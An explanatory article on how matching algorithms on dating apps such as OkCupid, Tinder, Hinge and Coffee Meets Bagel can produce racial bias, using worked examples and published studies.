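# Racial bias in matching and recommendation algorithms, with dating apps as the main case

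## How matching algorithms work and how race can enter them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will like. Shops use these systems to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. Dating apps, job boards and social networks use them to suggest people, so the choices also affect the people being suggested. Someone whose profile the software rarely shows gets few chances of a date, an interview or a following, even if other users would have liked the profile. A recommender system is racially biased if it serves some racial groups worse than others. This bias can arise even when the software has no record of anyone's race, which makes it hard for users to prove and easy for a company to overlook.

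On a dating app, a suggestion succeeds only if both people accept it. Researchers call this kind of system a reciprocal recommender. It has to predict two decisions, while a film recommender has to predict only the viewer's.

### From filters to a ranked list

An app usually starts with hard filters, which remove every profile that breaks a rule the user has set, such as an age range or a maximum distance. On Hinge, a large American dating app, users can mark some preferences as dealbreakers, and two people see each other only if each meets the other's dealbreakers. Hinge's preferences include ethnicity, so race can enter at this first step through a race filter, which lets a user exclude profiles by stated race or ethnicity.

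For the profiles that remain, the app estimates a match probability, the chance that two users will both like each other. In its simplest form this is a product:

P(match) = P(viewer likes candidate) × P(candidate likes viewer)

If the viewer would like the candidate with probability 0.5 and the candidate would like the viewer with probability 0.1, the match probability is the product, 0.05. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, use this product and add a factor for attention, because people do not read a list to the end. One common assumption is that a user looks at the profile in position k with probability 1/k, so the fifth profile gets a fifth as much attention as the first.

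Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, lists arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means among the alternatives to multiplying the two sides' scores, and notes that their performance depends on the application and on the scale of the scores. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two pairs. Suppose that in a lopsided pair, one person would like the other with probability 0.9 and the other would reciprocate with probability 0.1, while in a balanced pair both probabilities are 0.4. The arithmetic mean ranks the lopsided pair first, at 0.5 against 0.4, but the product ranks the balanced pair first, at 0.16 against 0.09. An app that uses the arithmetic mean will therefore send more people towards candidates who are unlikely to reciprocate than one that uses the product.

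The last step is ranking, which can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in outcome. Tomita and Yokoyama give an example with one viewer and two candidates who both like the viewer. The viewer is certain to like the first candidate and has a 0.9 probability of liking the second. The viewer always looks at the top profile but reaches the next one only half the time. Always putting the first candidate on top produces the most matches, with an expected 1 for the first candidate and 0.45 for the second. If each candidate gets the top place half the time, the expected numbers are 0.75 and 0.675. Always favouring the first candidate therefore widens the gap between them from one tenth to more than half, while adding 0.025 matches to a total of about 1.4.

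Companies describe their systems in similar terms, though they don't publish the code. Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system* (2025) describes a system that gathers profiles, weighs signals, scores the profiles and filters them last. The signals include how often other people like or pass on the same profile. Users can also choose a "Not sorted" view, which shows profiles in random order instead of ranking them. In 2025, Hinge introduced a deep-learning system that predicts both users' interest in each other. According to Hinge's note on profiling, the same process determines which profiles a user sees and who is shown that user's profile.

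### Collaborative filtering, and race without a race field

Many systems estimate who will like whom using collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's choices from those of users who behaved similarly. Suppose a new user likes profiles 1 and 2 and skips profile 3. The app finds earlier users who made the same three choices and checks what else they chose. Most of them liked profile 4 and skipped profile 5, so the app moves profile 4 up the new user's list and profile 5 down. This method doesn't require any information about the people in the profiles.

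Now suppose that profiles 3 and 5 belong to Black users, and that many of the earlier users tend to skip Black profiles. The new user may have skipped profile 3 because of a blurred photo, but the app still groups this user with the earlier ones and ranks profile 5 lower. A racial pattern in some people's choices has shaped the list shown to someone who may not share it, even though the software never used a race field. Hinge describes the general mechanism when it warns users that, after a quick skip, the system may rule out that person "and others like them".

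Collaborative filtering is popular because it works. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) compared several algorithms on a large dataset from a Chinese dating site and found that collaborative filtering clearly beat matching on the content of profiles. A company that gave it up would probably make less accurate recommendations. The essay *Dating through the Filters* argues that the same strength is an ethical problem on dating apps because, when users' past choices favour white men and women, an algorithm that learns from them can make users' behaviour more uniform and worsen the bias. This argument is based on how the method works, not on measurements from any particular app.

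A proxy is a feature that is not race but carries information about it. Names and neighbourhoods are familiar proxies, and a pattern of likes can be one too. The best direct evidence that behaviour reveals personal traits concerns gender. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) cites an earlier result by the same authors that film ratings alone predict a user's gender with 80 per cent accuracy. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) found that private demographic information can be recovered from the internal profiles a recommender builds of its users, even when the training data did not contain it. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör and Penz, 2022) lists race and location alongside gender as traits that collaborative filtering picks up, but its attack on the model tried to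 recover only gender. The claim that likes on a dating app encode race is therefore an inference, though a strong one wherever users choose partly by race, because their likes then record race more directly than film ratings record gender.

Tinder, for instance, says its algorithm does not track ethnicity. It also says it suggests profiles with photos like those a member has already liked, and shows a member's profile to more people who liked similar photos. Its examples of similarity are festivals, beaches and the outdoors. Tinder does not say whether its measure of similarity also responds to skin colour or facial features, so the system could sort people by appearance even if both statements are true.

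### Three explanations for a racial gap

One explanation for racial bias in matching is the training data, the records of past likes and rejections from which an algorithm learns to predict. *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the 25 most popular dating apps on iOS. It found that matching algorithms often define a good match by earlier good matches, so a user with several white matches will probably be shown more white people, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination*. The review relied on terms of service, visible features and what was known of the algorithms, so it is better evidence of how the apps are designed than of how large the effect is. If the data are the cause, any competent team that trains on the same records should produce much the same racial gap, and correcting the records or giving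 more weight to examples from a small group should shrink it.

Another explanation is that bias enters through proxies and design choices, including the features the system uses, the quantity it maximises and the rule that turns scores into a list. If so, two apps with identical users and identical records can treat a minority very differently. This explanation also covers commercial incentives. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* found that a user's chance of being recommended on one platform rose significantly with the user's popularity. Its model suggests that a company might leave this bias in place because treating everyone equally can lower both revenue and matches. Recommendations that maximise revenue are harder on unpopular users than recommendations that maximise matches, but the two aims are often compatible. The study grouped users by popularity, not race, so it is relevant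 to race only where a racial group is, on average, less popular with other users.

Race may also enter through the developers. Apryl Williams, a sociologist who wrote *Not My Type*, argues that designers build dating apps around the experience of white users. In an interview with the Mozilla Foundation, Williams describes a hunch among users of colour that the apps show them only to certain people, and adds that outsiders cannot see the code. The AI Equality Toolbox's *The social impact of development practices on dating*, which summarises Jessica Pidoux's research on Tinder and its patents, concludes that development choices put efficiency and profit first. This does not show whether a team with different members would have had other priorities. If the make-up of the team matters in its own right, teams that differ in race or gender should produce differently biased systems from the same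 data and instructions, but outsiders cannot run that comparison inside a dating company.

The three explanations can apply at the same time. For example, a team may overlook a proxy for race because it would harm nobody on the team, in which case who the developers are affects the outcome through the design. Telling the explanations apart requires seeing what happens when one factor changes and the rest stay fixed.

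### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much an app's design can affect matches by itself. Each side of an imaginary app has 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Each person likes a member of their own group with probability 0.30 and a member of the other group with probability 0.20, independently of everyone else. Each viewer sees ten profiles from the other side. When a viewer likes someone, the app shows the viewer to that person, as the Dutch dating app Breeze guarantees. A viewer therefore matches with each person they see with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 if the two are in the same group, and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 if they are in different groups.

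Both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, but a randomly chosen viewer likes an A profile with probability 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.29, and a B profile with probability 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21. B members do worse only because most viewers belong to group A. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) sets out the same reasoning for an app whose users are mostly light-skinned and tend to prefer their own ethnicity.

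The app now has to pick ten profiles for each viewer. It can pick at random, rank by each viewer's personal match probabilities, or rank by general popularity, meaning the average chance that a viewer likes the profile. The table counts the matches that begin with viewers on one side and assumes the app breaks ties at random.

| | Random display | Personal match probability | General popularity |
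|---|---|---|---|
| Expected matches per A viewer | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected matches per B viewer | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average showings per A profile | 10 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Average showings per B profile | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B profiles in an A viewer's ten | 1 on average | 0 | 0 |
| A profiles in a B viewer's ten | 9 on average | 0 | 10 |
| Total expected matches | 810 | 900 | 850 |

If the app shows profiles at random, an A viewer sees on average nine A profiles and one B profile, which gives 9 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.85 expected matches. A B viewer sees the same mix and gets 9 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.45. B members therefore get about half as many matches as A members, even though the app treats every profile alike.

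Ranking by personal match probability eliminates that gap. Every viewer gets ten profiles from the same group, which gives an average of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 matches, and the total is the highest of the three. But nobody ever sees a member of the other group, although each viewer would have liked one in five of them.

Ranking by general popularity removes B profiles from every list, including the lists of B viewers. This is an extreme form of popularity bias, which means showing popular people even more often than their popularity warrants. The popularity gap is only 0.29 to 0.21, but A profiles get all the exposure (how often a profile is shown to others) and B profiles get none. B viewers can still find a match among the A profiles they see, but no match begins with someone noticing a B member. If both sides receive such lists, an A member can expect about 1.84 matches and a B member 0.40. A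 company that tracked only the total would still count this as an improvement on random display, with 850 matches against 810.

These results are extreme because the example assumes that any given viewer finds all members of a group equally attractive. On a real app, some B members are more popular than most A members, and tastes vary within groups, so a ranking would show fewer minority members rather than none. Real preferences also need not be symmetrical. These differences are more likely to change the size of each effect than its direction.

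Segregation, low exposure and fewer matches are therefore different harms, and an app can cause one without the others. Segregation concerns who sees whom, exposure is how often anyone sees a profile, and matches are the outcome users want. In the example, personal ranking segregates users completely but doesn't reduce group B's exposure or matches. Random display causes no segregation and gives B members full exposure, but they still get fewer matches.

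Whether a company or an outside researcher notices these effects depends on the fairness metric they use, a number that measures how unequally a system treats groups. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss several. Demographic parity requires that the average member of each group get the same outcome. If the outcome is exposure, random display and personal ranking both satisfy it, so it detects neither the halved matches nor the segregation. Equity requires that groups receive outcomes in proportion to some notion of merit. If merit means popularity, a B profile should appear 0.21/0.29, or 72 per cent, as often as an A profile, so random display would count as too generous to group B. No app can meet both standards here. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think equity suits dating poorly because it implies that some ethnic groups deserve less attention than others.

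A third metric, conditional demographic parity, compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as how active they are on the app. Adjusting for activity seems reasonable because an app has little reason to show the profiles of people who have stopped using it. But de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that people may become less active because the app seldom shows them. The metric would then miss part of the harm it is meant to detect.

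### How a first gap grows

The worked example covers a single round. Real apps retrain on records from the previous round, which depend partly on which profiles the app displayed. Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, describe how the logs of reciprocal recommenders over-represent popular profiles because earlier versions of the system displayed them more, and how the next version learns from those logs. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which the algorithm's choices shape the data it learns from next.

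Suppose the imaginary app first shows profiles at random, then shows each one in proportion to the likes it collected in the previous round. With ten showings each, the average A profile collects 2.9 likes and the average B profile 2.1, so in the next round the app shows a B profile 72 per cent as often as an A profile. Even though users' tastes stay the same, B profiles now collect fewer likes because they are shown less often. The figure falls to 52 per cent after the second update, 38 per cent after the third and one fifth after the fifth.

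This version goes wrong because the app counts likes without dividing them by showings. If it used the rate, the B profiles would stay at 72 per cent. Kawamura and colleagues propose refining this idea by weighting each recorded outcome in inverse proportion to the chance that the app would display the pair. The correction works only if every relevant pair has some chance of being shown. Under strict popularity ranking the B profiles have none, so they generate no new records and the app never gets the data to check its first estimate of them.

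Users also react to poor recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which disadvantaged groups receive progressively worse recommendations, and badly served users produce less data for the system to learn from. Some of them leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform on which one of two groups ended up as 8.9 per cent of the users. That group was not under-represented at the start, so the loop created the imbalance.

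A feedback loop can also favor a minority. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated friend suggestions on networks derived from 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, with the users divided by age into a majority and a minority. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users accepted or rejected three suggestions each, and the recommender then trained on the changed network. Minorities whose members linked mostly to each other gained more than their proportional share of exposure, while those whose members linked mostly to the majority lost exposure. In both the majority and the minority, a few users came to make up most of the suggestions, regardless of whom the group tended to link to.

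*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) complicates this by using another measure of visibility, the share of minority members among the top tenth of a network as ranked by PageRank, which scores how central a person's position is. A minority that kept to itself lost visibility under most algorithms once it was fairly large, though not under collaborative filtering. The effect of a loop on a minority seems to depend on the combination of the group's size, its linking habits and the algorithm. Both studies concern social networks, where one person can follow another without asking. Neither result carries over directly to the B members of the worked example, who are close to neutral under random display by Fabbri and colleagues' measure of in-group preference.

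Feedback loops also make it hard to judge whether a correction works. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the field, researchers evaluate most corrections on a single round of training and testing. In simulations of many rounds, some corrections work at first but later stop working. A correction that closes a racial gap at launch therefore needs a second test after the app has retrained on the choices users made under it.

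## OkCupid and Tinder: what users' choices teach an algorithm

Any racial pattern in users' likes, messages and replies becomes part of a matching algorithm's training data, but dating companies rarely publish those records. The main exception is OkCupid, an American dating site whose co-founder, Christian Rudder, released figures on race between 2009 and 2014. The figures cover millions of people but are more than a decade old.

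### What OkCupid measured

*Your Race Affects Whether People Write You Back* (Rivas, 2009) reported that OkCupid's first analysis covered the messaging habits of almost a million people. The site calculated a match percentage for each pair of users from their questionnaire answers. In a random sample of 500,000 people, a first message was usually more likely to get a reply when the match percentage was higher. Rudder found that users of different star signs matched each other about equally well and replied at about the same rates. Users of different races also matched about equally well, but their reply rates differed widely.

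OkCupid later deleted the post, but *How Race Matters in Online Dating*, by Wingman, a company that sells advice on dating profiles, reproduces many of the numbers. White men got more replies than other men from almost every group of women. Asian women answered 21.9 per cent of first messages from non-white men, Hispanic women 22.9 per cent and white women 23.0 per cent. Black women replied about a quarter more often than women in general, yet their own first messages got by far the fewest replies, even from Black men. White men answered 40.5 per cent of the messages women sent them, and non-white men 48.1 per cent.

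OkCupid chose the users in this comparison so that photos had roughly equal attractiveness ratings across groups. That control probably hides part of the gap. If users rate Black women's photos lower because of race, then matching on ratings selects unusually attractive Black women, and any shortfall in their replies is in addition to the penalty in their ratings. The post describes no adjustment for income, education or message content, so factors other than the reader's reaction to race may explain some of the difference in replies. An algorithm trained on the replies will learn the gap whatever its cause.

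Rudder's *Race and Attraction, 2009* (2014) returned to the subject with data from about 25 million accounts. This time Rudder measured how attractive one group found another, compared with how attractive it found the average man or woman on the site. Williams's *Not My Type* gives the 2014 figures for women's ratings of Asian and Black men.

| Women doing the rating | Asian men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
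| Asian | +24% | −27% |
| Black | −13% | +23% |
| Latina | −14% | −16% |
| White | −12% | −8% |

In the 2009 ratings, non-Black men gave Black women lower ratings, while Black men had little racial preference. Rudder wrote that racial bias had, if anything, grown slightly by 2014. In a talk quoted by Big Think, he said that Black users overall got about three quarters as many messages, positive votes and replies as white or Latino users.

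Rudder also found that a few extreme users were not responsible, since 82 per cent of non-Black men showed some bias against Black women. Showing some bias is a low threshold, because about half of these men would have rated Black women slightly below average by chance even if they had all ignored race. The figure is good evidence that the bias was widespread, but it does not measure how strong it was in a typical man. DateHookup, a site with a larger share of Black and Latino users, showed the same basic pattern.

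Users' stated opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. New Statesman (2012) reports that only 6 per cent of OkCupid users called interracial marriage a bad idea, while 38 per cent (45 per cent of white users and 20 per cent of non-white users) said they would strongly prefer to date someone of their own racial background. Between 2009 and 2014, users' answers to such questions became less biased, but their ratings of one another did not. A company that looked only at the answers could conclude that race was becoming less important on its site while its algorithm kept learning from unchanged behaviour.

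### Do match scores predict race?

In a summary of his essay *Dating through the Filters* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Karim Nader attributes to Rudder the stronger claim that OkCupid's match scores are the best way to predict a user's race. If that were true, the score would be a powerful proxy for race, and ranking profiles by it would sort people by race.

Rudder's words give the claim little support. *Dating through the Filters* quotes two passages from page 101 of his book *Dataclysm* (2014). In one, Rudder remarks that "racial neutrality is only in theory". In the other, he recommends the match percentage as a simple way to compare two people, whatever their races. Comparing two people's compatibility is different from guessing their race. The 2009 analysis also counts against the claim, because its argument depended on match percentages being roughly even across races. In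 an essay for TIME, Williams, a critic of the industry, reads the book in the opposite way to Nader, taking Rudder to suggest that race has no bearing on compatibility but that opinions about race can make or break a match.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Even with equal averages, a user's full set of questionnaire answers, or the list of people with whom the user scores highest, might carry information about race. The OkCupid figures do not test this.

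Race could affect OkCupid's rankings more directly. Williams recalls Rudder explaining at a 2015 sociology conference that the site chose matches using a score that combined attractiveness ratings, how often users sent and answered messages, and how much traffic they generated. By Rudder's figures, Black users received fewer positive votes, messages and replies. A score based on these measures would tend to rank them lower even if the questionnaire treated everyone equally. How much lower is unknown, because OkCupid's published figures cover what users did, not how often the site showed each group.

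### Own-group preference and a shared ranking

OkCupid users may prefer their own group, and they may also share a ranking that places some groups above others. The table of women's ratings shows both patterns. Asian and Black women rated men of their own group well above average, while women outside each group rated its men below average. Preference for one's own group cannot explain all of these low ratings, because women did not mark down all outsiders. In the 2009 ratings, white women rated white men 17 per cent above average and Latino men 1 per cent above average. Williams makes the same point about men's ratings, in which Black women got lower scores from men outside their group but Asian and Latina women did not.

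An algorithm that learns a shared ranking treats a minority differently from one that learns own-group preference. On the imaginary app from the worked example, which shows each viewer ten profiles, ranking by personal match probability gave everyone 0.9 expected matches when people preferred their own group. If everyone, including members of group B, instead likes A profiles with probability 0.30 and B profiles with probability 0.20, the match probability is 0.09 for two A members (0.30 × 0.30), 0.06 for a mixed pair (0.30 × 0.20) and 0.04 for two B members (0.20 × 0.20).

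The same ranking method now fills every list with A profiles, because even a B viewer is more likely to match with an A member than with another B member. An A viewer can expect 0.9 matches and a B viewer 0.6. Personalised lists therefore no longer protect the minority's matches.

The disadvantage caused by own-group preference also depends on group size in a way that the one caused by a shared ranking does not. If the two groups were equally large and the app showed profiles at random, own-group preference would give every viewer 0.65 expected matches, while the shared ranking would still give A viewers 0.75 and B viewers 0.50. A minority disadvantaged only by its size would therefore do better as it grew or on an app of its own, but a group at the bottom of a shared ranking would remain at a disadvantage on any app where the ranking held.

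What an algorithm learns from users can depend on which of their choices the company records. In OkCupid's 2009 ratings, women of every group preferred men of their own race. In the 2009 replies, Asian and Hispanic women favoured white men even more exclusively than white women did. Discover's *Patterns of response rates on OkCupid by sex & race* found the same preference for white men among women in general. Curington, Lundquist and Lin, in *The Dating Divide* (2021), likewise describe white men as the most sought-after men in every group they studied, whereas non-white men tended to prefer women of their own group to white women. A system trained on OkCupid's ratings would therefore learn more own-group preference than one trained on its replies, which would learn more of a ranking shared across groups.

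The ranking of racial groups also differs between communities. Cassidy and Rosenberger studied 705 men in Los Angeles and 463 in Sydney on Jack'd, a gay dating app, using a feature that reveals users' actual behaviour. In both cities, Asian and white users most preferred Asian men as partners. On OkCupid, by contrast, white women rated Asian men 12 per cent below average. A system trained on one community's choices could therefore apply that community's ranking to another that doesn't share it.

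### Experiments with mock profiles

It is hard to separate the effect of race from that of everything else in a profile using dating records. Experimenters can do this better because they make up the profiles and decide who sees them. Dolan (2021), in *New study indicates that potential partners experience a large penalty for being Black*, describes an experiment by Chopik and Johnson in which 2,679 participants accepted or rejected people on an imitation of Tinder. Attractiveness and race influenced their decisions most. Participants favoured their own group, but Black, Asian and Hispanic profiles carried a further penalty that this preference did not explain. The experiment is evidence of a shared ranking that does not rely on a dating company's records.

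Dutch researchers ran a similar study with 110 profiles and two samples, of 252 and 270 adults, according to PsyPost's *New research examines ethnic and educational assortative mating on dating apps*. They varied whether the person pictured was white and whether the name sounded Dutch. Attractiveness again mattered most. *Assortative (online) dating* (2022) reports that participants of Dutch ancestry were more likely to choose white profiles but no more likely to choose Dutch-sounding names. On an app where the photo fills the screen, users apparently respond to the picture, so hiding names but not photos might change little.

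Participants in these experiments knew that no date would follow, so they may have swiped differently than they would on their own phones. A test on a real app avoids this problem. For *"Hey Beautiful"; Race and Gender on Tinder*, Chwe, Williams and Robertson put synthetic profiles on Tinder, using stock photos of women of several races, to see how each fared. But a profile on a live app can collect few likes either because users dislike it or because the algorithm rarely shows it. An outside researcher who doesn't know how often the profile was shown can measure only the combined result.

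SwipeStats' *Dating App Statistics by Race*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a 2024 experiment in the *Journal of Population Research*. According to the post, thousands of real Tinder users swiped on profiles that differed only in the race of the person pictured, and white, Asian and Latino users were all less likely to accept the Black profiles. But Tinder doesn't tell a profile's owner who rejected it, so researchers outside the company could not calculate an acceptance rate for each racial group from live swipes alone. They could do so with recruited participants and mock profiles, but that experiment would measure Tinder-style choices rather than behavior on Tinder. The percentage in the post is therefore too uncertain to use as an estimate of what happens on the app.

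### Choices among the people on offer

Even accurate records of behaviour reflect both whom people prefer and whom they see. OkCupid illustrated this with 82 million messages. White users received 89 per cent of all messages from the site's four largest racial groups, a share that reflects their numbers as well as any preference for them. Asian users sent about three times as many messages to white users as to other Asians, but white users outnumbered Asian users by 19 to 1. Per available person, Asians were therefore about six times as likely to write to another Asian as to a white user (1 ÷ (3/19) ≈ 6.3). After the same adjustment, every group preferred itself, and white users did so least.

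The adjustment assumes that everyone chooses from the whole national membership, but most people look for dates nearby, and Asian Americans are not evenly spread across the country. If the typical Asian user lived where white users outnumbered Asians by only 5 to 1, the same messages would imply a preference of 1.7 to 1 instead of 6.3 to 1. Figures for a single city are more reliable. In Baltimore, one user in five was Black, and half the messages from Black users went to other Black users. Assuming the site showed them everyone in the city, Black users there were four times as likely to write to a given Black person as to a given person of another race.

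Population size can also distort comparisons between groups. *Dating through the Filters* cites a study by Mendelsohn and colleagues in which Black daters were ten times as likely to contact a white person as white daters were to contact a Black person. On a site with nine white users for every Black one, people who ignored race would send 90 per cent of their messages to white users and 10 per cent to Black users, which alone would produce a ninefold difference. A large ratio like this is weak evidence of preference until researchers adjust it for the number of people available in each group.

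People also avoid messaging those they expect to reject them. Kevin Lewis, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, examined first messages and first replies between heterosexual OkCupid users, with the text of the messages removed. Users mostly wrote first to people of their own race. But UC San Diego's *Race and Romance, Online* reports that they were more willing to reply to someone of another race than earlier research had suggested. After replying, they also started more interracial conversations themselves, though this effect faded in about a week. Lewis argues that people assume those of other races will not be interested, and that a message from one of them corrects the assumption.

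If Lewis is right, users may not message someone because they are pessimistic about their chances, rather than because they feel no attraction. An algorithm that treats the missing message as dislike will stop showing them that candidate, which removes the chance that the candidate will write first and change their mind. The finding also gives designers some room to act, because users' willingness to date across racial lines evidently changes with who makes the first move. But the effect is short-lived, which suggests that a single well-chosen introduction would not be enough.

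There is also offline evidence that opportunity matters. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, cites research on British speed dating in which the mix of people at an event often influenced proposals more than preferences about partners' traits did. On an app, the ranking determines the mix of people a user sees.

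### Have dating apps made society more segregated?

Apps that learn users' racial preferences and act on them may reduce the number of interracial couples, but the effect depends on the ways of meeting that the apps replaced. People who meet through friends, neighbours and colleagues often choose from segregated circles, so even a biased app may introduce them to a wider range of people.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether same-race marriage in the United States fell more in states where a dating platform's popularity rose more. From the American Community Survey, a large government survey, they took 766,074 household heads who had married between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 87.7 per cent had a spouse of the same race, with rates of 90.9 per cent for white people, 85.0 per cent for Black people, 82.3 per cent for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 76.0 per cent for Hispanic people. Because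 companies do not publish usage by state, the researchers measured the popularity of eleven dating platforms by how often people in each state searched for their names each year. They controlled for fixed differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

A rise of one standard deviation in Tinder's local popularity was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of marriages between people of the same race. The estimate ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 points as the researchers varied the controls. The effect was stronger among people born after 1980 and those with internet access at home, as one would expect if Tinder were the cause. Greater popularity of eHarmony was associated with a fall of 0.4 points, and greater popularity of Match.com or Zoosk with a rise of 0.5 points. Hinge had no detectable effect.

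Race filters explain only part of this variation. Match.com and Zoosk had them and Tinder did not, but eHarmony also had them in its paid version. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the platforms' different users and matching methods also contributed. Their data cannot isolate the effect of a recommendation algorithm.

The authors note that the Tinder effect equals nearly 30 per cent of the three-point national decline in same-race marriage over the period. This comparison does not measure Tinder's share of the decline, which would depend on how far the app's popularity rose across the country, because the method deliberately removes nationwide changes. The estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with Tinder alone in the model, but only at the 10 per cent level with all eleven platforms.

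Before Tinder launched, same-race marriage had changed in similar ways in the states where the app later became most popular and in the other states, so an older trend is less likely to explain the result. The method also requires assuming that the states where Tinder caught on were not unusually responsive to it, which no test can confirm. Hwang and colleagues try to make this assumption more believable by controlling for each state's racial attitudes, population, education and share of single people. Searches are also only an indirect measure of Tinder use.

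The researchers also surveyed 1,986 Black and white Americans in 2022 about their serious relationships to learn which people accounted for the change. Many respondents had had several relationships, so the researchers could compare partners the same person had met online and offline. This comparison controls for any lasting trait that makes someone both more likely to date online and more open to other races. In densely populated areas, people were less likely to have a same-race partner when they had met online, unless they strongly preferred their own race. In sparsely populated areas, meeting online made no significant difference overall. People there with a strong same-race preference were more likely to find a same-race partner online than offline, but only if they used a race filter. The respondents came from paid online panels and reported their own histories, so the survey is better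 evidence about how the effect arises than about its size in the population.

The evidence is therefore against a general claim that dating apps have made American marriage more segregated. Hwang and colleagues say their results agree with earlier surveys in the United States and Europe that linked online dating to more mixed couples. These findings don't rule out racial bias within the apps. The overall rate of same-race marriage can fall because, for example, more white and Asian people marry each other, with no improvement for Black users. A sample of married people also leaves out anyone who spent years on an app without finding a partner.

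## Coffee Meets Bagel and Hinge: users who suspected sorting by race

Dating companies can count how often they show each group's profiles, but each user sees only the profiles shown to them. Users of Coffee Meets Bagel and Hinge noticed racial patterns in those profiles and suspected that the software was sorting people by race. Coffee Meets Bagel explained how its software did so, but the cause of the patterns Hinge users saw is still uncertain.

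### "No preference" on Coffee Meets Bagel

Coffee Meets Bagel sent each user one suggestion a day. BuzzFeed News' *The Dating App That Knows You Secretly Aren't Into Guys From Other Races* (2016) describes an Arab woman who told the app her ethnicity but chose "no preference" for the ethnicity of her matches. All the men it sent her appeared to be Arab or Muslim, judging by their names and photos. The reporter's friends and colleagues had similar stories, and some had quit the app because of it. The AI Incident Database's *Coffee Meets Bagel* entry dates the problem to July 2013, so complaints may have begun well before the article.

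Nobody counted the suggestions, so the evidence for the pattern is a handful of recollections, but there is better evidence for its cause because it came from the company. Coffee Meets Bagel's customer service told one woman that the app took "no preference" to mean she didn't care about ethnicity, even if every suggestion had the same one, so it sent her people who strongly preferred her ethnic group. Customer service added that users who state no preference still tend to favour their own ethnicity. Dawoon Kang, one of the app's founders, told BuzzFeed News that the app relied on this general tendency only until it knew enough about the individual user.

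The company described two mechanisms, other users' stated preferences and a guess about the woman's own taste. Stated preferences could have produced the pattern without any guess. Suppose an app has 100 men and 100 women, with ten of each from a minority. The minority men accept only minority women, and nobody else states a preference. If the app must send every man an acceptable woman each day, and can send each woman to only one man, it has to send all ten minority women to the ten minority men. Those women will see only men of their own group, even though they stated no preference.

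White women with no racial preference told the reporter that they saw mostly Asian men. An app that assumed they wanted their own race would have shown them white men, but other members' stated preferences may also explain this pattern. When the company analysed its members' settings, every white woman who had named just one race had named white. If the app showed many of its white men to those women, a larger share of the men left for white women who were open to anyone would have been Asian. The company's membership at the time was 55 per cent white and 29 per cent Asian.

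An app should rely less on its guess about a user's taste as the user makes choices, but the guess can limit whom the user sees and so keep the app from correcting it. The journalist Amanda Chicago Lewis wrote in LA Weekly that after almost three months on the app she was still asking why she got only Asian men. At one suggestion a day, she would have made nearly 90 choices by then. If all the men were Asian, the app could not have learned from those choices how she would respond to anyone else.

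In this episode, a design choice clearly affected who saw whom. "No preference" can mean that any mixture is acceptable or that the user wants variety, and Coffee Meets Bagel built its system on the first meaning. It could have offered a separate setting for variety. If Kang was right about users' behaviour, people who chose that setting might have received fewer mutual likes, but they would have known what they were choosing.

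### Changing the race label on Hinge

*No Love For Us?* (Cassandra, 2024), an article on the entertainment site The Shade Room, reported in June 2024 that Black women on TikTok were accusing Hinge of limiting their visibility. Some said their options had expanded after they changed their stated race to white. One of them, Katavia James, noticed that her matches were much better, according to Kobbie, writing for the South African radio station YFM. Another said she got four or five likes a day after the change, up from one to three a week. The Washington Post covered the wider subject that October. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes the article as showing how Williams's research reveals algorithmic bias.

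A Hinge spokesperson told The Shade Room that the app looks for "mutual compatibility". The factors include who meets a user's preferences, including ethnicity, and "whose preferences you also meet", as well as the profiles the user has liked, skipped and matched with. The spokesperson did not address whether Hinge's ranking put Black women lower.

That reply shows why changing the label cannot reveal what the algorithm does. The change affects which race filters a woman passes. Suppose that, of 100 men near her, 30 accept only white women, 10 accept only Black women and 60 accept anyone. With a Black label she can see 70 of them. With a white label she can see 90, including 30 the app could not have shown her before. She would notice the difference even if the ranking ignored race. The new men might also seem better matches if men who filter for white women differ from other men in education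 or income.

It is unclear whether the label also changes Hinge's predictions. In *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024), Justin McLeod, then Hinge's chief executive, told Fortune that the app builds a "taste profile" from whom users like and who likes them back. McLeod did not say whether a user's stated ethnicity is an input. Even if it isn't, the label can affect predictions indirectly by changing which filters the woman passes. Different men then see her profile, and their likes and skips become data about her.

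The app may also treat an edited profile as new and show it to more people for a while. Neither McLeod nor the spokesperson said whether Hinge does this. Some users evidently believe that resetting a profile helps, since Ventresca found TikTok videos explaining how to do it to "reboot" the dating pool. Anyone who resets a profile and changes the race label at the same time cannot tell which change affected the results.

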